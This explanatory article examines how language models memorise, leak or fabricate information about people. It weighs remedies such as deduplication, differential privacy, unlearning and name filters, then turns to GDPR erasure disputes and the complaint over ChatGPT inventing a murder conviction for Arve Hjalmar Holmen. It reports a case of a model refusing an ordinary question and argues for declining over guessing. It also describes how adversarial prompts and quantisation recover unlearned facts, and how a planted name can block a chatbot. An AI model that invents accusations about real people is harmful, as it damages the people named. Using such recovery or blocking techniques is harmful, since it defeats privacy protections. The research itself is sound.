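
OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to a question such as "Why did Orvane Tarrow go to prison?", which a model could answer as asked only by inventing a crime. The notes list no change specific to named people.

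These rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. In March 2026 the company called the document partly a target and acknowledged that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. Such documents may also leave out some of a company's models. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), applies to its general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An assessor therefore has to test the product that people use.

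## Ways to prevent, correct or erase such outputs

Developers can act before, during or after a model's training. No remedy works for every output, because a famous surname, a leaked address and an invented criminal conviction have different causes.

The model only weakly favoured "B" after "Richard", so a fair test of a remedy would measure the probability of Spencer's full name before and after the change, not just check whether the completion disappears.

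### Cleaning and choosing the training text

Removing duplicates from the training text is probably the remedy that takes the fewest resources. A program searches for passages that occur more than once, such as a news agency report that 200 papers reprinted, and keeps a single copy of each. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on the cleaned text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better, which offsets some of the computing used to remove the duplicates.

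Deduplication helps a lot because memorisation rises steeply with repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. But deduplication does little when a name recurs because the person is famous. Many journalists described Spencer in their own words, and a program that looks for copied passages doesn't remove their articles.

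Developers can also delete personal details. Email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats, so a simple search pattern finds most of them, but it also catches the numbers of shops and helplines that people may need. Names are harder to find because they have no such format. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles "Albania". The models had to pick out the personal information in two-sentence texts where the name could refer to a person or a thing. The share of these names that they found was 20–40% lower than for the most popular American first names.

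Pham and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous texts, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary prose. They also tested the redaction of short texts, not the cleaning of a training set. Still, the names such a program would miss are rare ones, and Wolfe and Caliskan found that models already tie rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they occur. A cleaning program could delete many mentions of a common name like Williams but leave a rare one like Albanir in the only crime story that mentions it.

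Deleting every name would stop a model from completing "Richard" with "B. Spencer", but it would also stop the model from saying who wrote *Hamlet*.

A third option is to leave out whole sources. The best test of this concerned biological weapons, not people. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training text was filtered to remove documents on that subject. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning it later from up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering is less effective for a chatbot that searches the web.

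To keep out private records, a developer could exclude people-search sites and leaked databases from the training data and lose little of general value. Excluding Spencer's name is harder, because the developer would have to drop nearly every page that mentions him, including newspaper reports on the Charlottesville trial.

### Swapping names during training

A program could replace the first name in "Orvane Quist" with a random one each time the full name occurs in the training data. The model would then train on names like "Delmar Quist" and "Ilse Quist", and "Orvane" would no longer lead to any particular surname.

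Swapping names in the training text would work on "Richard", but it has a serious drawback in a base model, because each swap turns a true sentence about the minister into a false one about somebody else, and some of the new names will belong to real people. The method makes more sense in later training for a narrow task, such as reading CVs, where the names in the examples are supposed to mean nothing. The closest evidence comes from Shwartz and colleagues. After training on RACE and Winogrande, their RoBERTa model changed only 0.2% of its answers when the names changed, though neither dataset was built by swapping names.

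### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The training procedure M has random steps, so it can produce many different models from the same data. A small ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing one example barely changes how likely each model is. The δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

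Suppose a single page prints the baker Orvane Tarrow's home address. Without that page, training might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that writes the address by luck. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including the page can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. The program computes how each training example would adjust the model's parameters and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the adjustments from a large batch of examples and adds random noise to the total. The noise obscures details that come from a single example but not patterns that thousands of examples share.

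Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2, and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from its training text, it showed no detectable memorisation of what came next. The training method lowered the model's quality, which Google put roughly level with that of ordinary models from five years earlier, based on a comparison with models in GPT-2 XL's size class.

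The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. For k sequences, the factor grows to e^(kε). If Tarrow's address appears in ten sequences, the limit with ε = 2 is e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. The noise may still help in practice.

For the same reason, differential privacy would not prevent the completion "B. Spencer". His name is a widely shared pattern, which the method is designed to keep. The obscure facts it suppresses include harmless and accurate ones, such as the baker's regional prize.

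### Teaching a model to decline or to ask

A chat model can learn to say that it doesn't know someone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of one that hadn't learned to. They asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always the better policy. They propose telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score of answering is

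p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% sure of a birthday would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
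| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, and its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower. The models differ in other ways, so declining to answer may not explain all of the improvement, and the questions covered much more than people. But giving up a few right answers to avoid many wrong ones looks like an excellent trade for someone like Tarrow, about whom a model can accurately say almost nothing.

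Declining can go too far, as when Ferrando and colleagues made a model refuse a question about a famous basketball player.

When a name is ambiguous, asking the user who they mean is better than refusing. A chat model that receives only "Richard" can ask which Richard the user means without giving a surname. The user has to send one more message, and the link between "Richard" and Spencer remains in the model.

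### Checking claims against sources

Many chat products now search the web before they answer a question about a person. Searching helps most with fabrication, because a search for Tarrow and "fraud" finds nothing. It is less reliable for conflation. Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle combined two men, and each statement in it was true of one of them.

A useful check has to establish both that a source supports the claim and that the source is about the same person as the claim. Confirming that it is the same person usually takes a further detail, such as an age, employer or town. This checking makes answers slower and more expensive, and it doesn't protect privacy, because a correct home address passes both parts of the check.

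### Unlearning a real person

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen information. It starts with a forget set of information the model should lose and a retain set of information it should keep. The only exact method is to retrain the model without the forget set. Staufer notes that for language models this is expensive and requires access to all the data, unless the developer divided the data into parts beforehand and can retrain on just one of them.

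Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. A common one continues training with the objective

L = L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

Each L on the right is the model's average error in predicting the next token of that set. Training lowers the total, so the model gets better at the retain set and worse at the forget set. λ (lambda) controls the balance, and if it is too high, the model forgets much more than it should. Other methods find and edit the parameters that help recall a fact, or train a second model to imitate the first on everything except the material to be forgotten.

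The main test of unlearning on real people is *RWKU*, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024). It has 200 famous people as targets and 13,131 probes to check whether a model still gives facts about them. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 are questions, and 6,984 are adversarial prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Other probes check whether the model still gives facts about people and things related to the target. The developer receives only the target's name and the model, not the original training text, which is realistic for a deletion request.

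After unlearning, the models were worse at answering plain questions, but were more likely to reveal the facts in fill-in-the-blank sentences and under adversarial prompts. Methods that erased more also did more damage to knowledge of related subjects. A bare "Richard" works like a fill-in-the-blank sentence, so a model could decline to answer "Who is Richard B. Spencer?" and still write his surname after "Richard".

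Staufer criticises *RWKU* for covering only high-profile people and a narrow range of facts about them. Deletion requests would often come from private individuals, and nobody has a list of the information a model holds about them. He designed his own test, WikiMem, to produce that list so that a developer knows what to put in the forget set.

Two other experiments suggest that approximate unlearning mostly hides information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. The facts were independent, so learning one person's birthday should not help with another's. The models still regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in their first training, so the information must have remained in the weights.

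*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) showed that quantisation can restore supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining. Quantisation rounds a model's parameters to fewer possible values so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision, and 83% after rounding to four bits. These methods change each parameter only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. The tests used news articles and books rather than facts about people, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

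### The names that ChatGPT could not write

A filter checks a model's output before the user sees it, without changing the model. In late 2024, users found one by accident when they asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reported that ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, deleted what it had written and displayed an error message.

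Five other names had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Willison (2024) noted that OpenAI's developer interface was unaffected, so the block must have been in the ChatGPT apps rather than the model, which could still generate all six names.

Some of the names were blocked for fairly clear reasons. ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal, and had falsely accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about how to make OpenAI delete personal data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI handled Scorza's deletion request by blocking the name. OpenAI did not confirm this, and nobody outside the company seems to know why Faber was on the list.

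OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it fixed the error. According to Entrepreneur, ChatGPT then replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more details. The other five names were still blocked then.

ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" affected everyone who had that name, whatever its purpose. People online speculated that it concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, who told the Guardian he had not requested it, or a historian who died in 2023. A list of forbidden names had already caused the historian trouble, because official agencies confused him with a Chechen terrorist who used "David Mayer" as an alias.

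Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to make shared names unique. A filter that matches only letters can't distinguish between people with the same name. It could block a name only when it appears near a word from a false claim, such as "Brian Hood" near "bribery", but it would then also block the true account, in which Hood exposed the scandal. A filter for a private phone number avoids the problem of shared names because the number belongs to one subscriber.

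Blocking names has other drawbacks. A chatbot may be unable to summarise a document that contains a blocked name, so someone could add the name to a web page to stop the chatbot from using it. Users who notice a block can also infer that the person named may have complained.

### Which remedies would affect "Richard"

| Remedy | "B. Spencer" after "Richard" | Private record, such as a phone number | False claim about a person |
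|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Small, unpredictable effect | Large reduction if the record was copied often | Little effect |
| Removing personal details | Only if names go too | Works well for phone numbers and emails | Little effect |
| Leaving out sources | Only if nearly all pages about him go | Works for the sources left out | Little effect |
| Swapping names | Breaks the link | Separates the record from its owner | Can create new ones |
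| Differential privacy | Little effect | Strong protection for a record that occurs once | Little effect |
| Declining or asking | Works in a chat, not in bare text | Helps if the model has learned to withhold it | Best remedy for fabrication |
| Unlearning | May weaken the link | Hides the record, perhaps not for good | Often has no text to forget |
| Checking sources | No claim to check | No help if the record is correct | Works, but can miss conflation |
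| Filtering the output | Stops the full name, for namesakes too | Works for known numbers | Stops only claims already reported |

Nobody has tested these remedies on the Richard completion itself, so that column rests on how each one works.

The remedies that would reliably break the link to Spencer would also remove accurate information. A model without knowledge of him could not tell a student that he helped lead the Charlottesville rally. It might also be more likely to confuse him with Robert B. Spencer, because it would have no separate facts about Richard. Companies also use language models to moderate posts, and a moderation system that doesn't recognise an extremist leader's name will miss some posts that promote him.

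The benefit of unlearning Spencer is tiny by comparison, because the completion does so little harm, and it would not be worth doing even if it worked perfectly. A chat model that responds with "Which Richard?" avoids the awkward output, and users who want information about Spencer can still get it.

The case for removal is stronger when information about an extremist is unrelated to the extremism, such as a home address or a relative's medical history. The public loses nothing if developers filter those details out of the training text.

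### Rights to correction and erasure in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Article 15 lets them find out what data an organisation holds about them, Article 16 lets them have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain circumstances. Organisations normally have a month to act, and can extend this by two more. Article 5 also requires them to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data.

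The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information. For example, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that people could ask search engines to remove certain results for their names, it weighed privacy against the public interest. Google gets about 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals, according to figures Staufer cites. It approves requests about sensitive matters such as addresses and sexual orientation far more often than those about political or professional information. By that standard, a request to remove mentions of Spencer's leadership of a white supremacist organisation would probably fail, while Tarrow's request about his address would probably succeed.

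A search engine can comply with an erasure request by deleting an entry from its index, but a language model has no such entry for Tarrow. Whatever it learned about him in training is spread across parameters that also serve thousands of other purposes, which has led to a dispute about whether the model holds personal data.

### Whether a model contains personal data

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that a language model does not store personal data. A typical program splits "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains any information about her. The model stores only how tokens relate to one another, which the authority regards as general patterns of language. It contrasts them with the vehicle numbers and IP addresses that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, because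 those exist to point to a particular car or device.

The authority also doubts that extracting memorised records proves anything legally. Data counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by means that are legal and not disproportionately difficult. Attacks on language models require expertise, money and usually access to the training text, and they could break German law.

If this is right, people cannot demand that a company correct or erase anything inside a model, but they can still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company that uses a model is also not responsible for unlawful training by its developer, though the developer is.

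The argument that tokens contain no personal information is weak. Individual letters of the alphabet contain no information about Mia Müller either, but they do when arranged into a sentence about her. A model that reliably writes "Trump" after "Donald" has stored a relation between tokens that points to one man. The argument that extracting personal data takes too much effort is better, and the low recovery rates that Luo and colleagues found support it. But the authority describes extraction as observed in fine-tuned models, whereas GPT-2 leaked contact details without any fine-tuning. A user can also get a famous person's full name without an attack, by typing the first name.

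In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted a different view in response to questions from Ireland. The EDPB (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data cannot be considered anonymous in all cases. Information can remain "absorbed" in the parameters and still relate to a person, even in mathematical form. Authorities have to examine each model, and should accept that it is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data:

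- the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the probability that a user would obtain the data through queries, deliberately or not

The assessment has to cover all means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so it may be stricter for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can access. The opinion also lists measures that count in a developer's favour but are not decisive alone, including careful selection of sources, removal of irrelevant personal data, differential privacy and limits on outputs.

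A model designed to provide personal data from its training when asked about a specific person automatically fails the test, though the opinion doesn't apply this to any named product. General chatbots routinely answer questions about famous people, so their developers would struggle to show that the probability is insignificant for *any* person, as the test requires. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* goes further, arguing that some models are themselves personal data, so the rights to access, correction and erasure extend to what is inside them.

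The board's opinion carries more weight than a discussion paper from one German state because national authorities must take the utmost account of it. However, it is guidance on how authorities should apply the law, not a judgment, and it does not rule on any particular model.

New legislation has not yet settled the question. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. Their position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also add an article that allows companies to process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on that basis, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), but its legality has been disputed.

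The privacy group noyb objects in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the proposed article adds no real safeguards, because the right to object that it mentions would apply anyway. The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. Even if the article passes unchanged, it would settle only when a company may train on Tarrow's data and leave open whether the trained model contains it.

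### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and that they had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill his third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

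The story invented the crime but correctly stated that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) also calls the age gap between the boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. These details made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised them would have more reason to believe the rest. They don't show that the model had memorised a record about him, since it could have predicted Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, from his name.

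The complaint, filed with Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025, is that OpenAI broke the GDPR's accuracy principle. It cites the company's own warnings about errors as an admission that it can't comply. That inference is hasty, because the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. The stronger point is that OpenAI, by Holmen's account, sent him a standard reply when he complained to the company.

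noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its results about Holmen are accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data, and suggested a fine. The request for fine-tuning is awkward. To answer accurately who Holmen is, a model would need to learn more about a private man, which he may not want. The sensible result would be for it to reply that it doesn't know him.

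When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

ChatGPT stopped producing the story about Holmen after OpenAI connected it to web search. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he and noyb still worry the model has retained the story.

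noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. It had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real power over the model, but the Irish authority had taken the lead by 30 June 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum describes a lack of final decisions from European authorities about ChatGPT's first months, and suggests that the move to Ireland may have delayed other pending proceedings.

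### Why erasure is hard to verify

If the Irish authority ordered OpenAI to erase the false story and OpenAI reported that it had, Holmen couldn't verify this from outside. If he asked ChatGPT about himself again and got a harmless answer, the cause could be a changed model, a filter on his name, a web search that found better information, or luck. Only a changed model would mean the story had been erased.

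The authority could demand access to the unlearned model, but it would still need something to compare it with. The proper standard is a model trained in the same way but without the data. If the two models can't be distinguished, the erasure has succeeded. However, building the second model means repeating the training, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

Without it, the authority has to rely on attempts to get the information back. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the next will fail, as the results with retraining and quantisation suggest. Similarly, the EDPB says that passing a test of anonymity against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

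Even after a perfect erasure, a model may still infer correct details about a person, such as that a man with a Norwegian name speaks Norwegian, or work out an email address from its owner's name and employer. An auditor who counted these inferences as failed erasure would be asking the developer to erase general knowledge about Norway and email.

When a claim is fabricated, there may also be nothing specific to erase. A developer could test this by turning off web search and asking the original model about Holmen several hundred times, then doing the same with invented Norwegian names. If only his name produced the murder story, the model would have some association with him that the developer could try to make it unlearn. If the invented names produced similar stories, the cause would be the model's general tendency to invent biographies for people it has no information about. Erasing Holmen's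 data would then not protect other people who asked about themselves, and OpenAI would do better to train the model to decline such questions.
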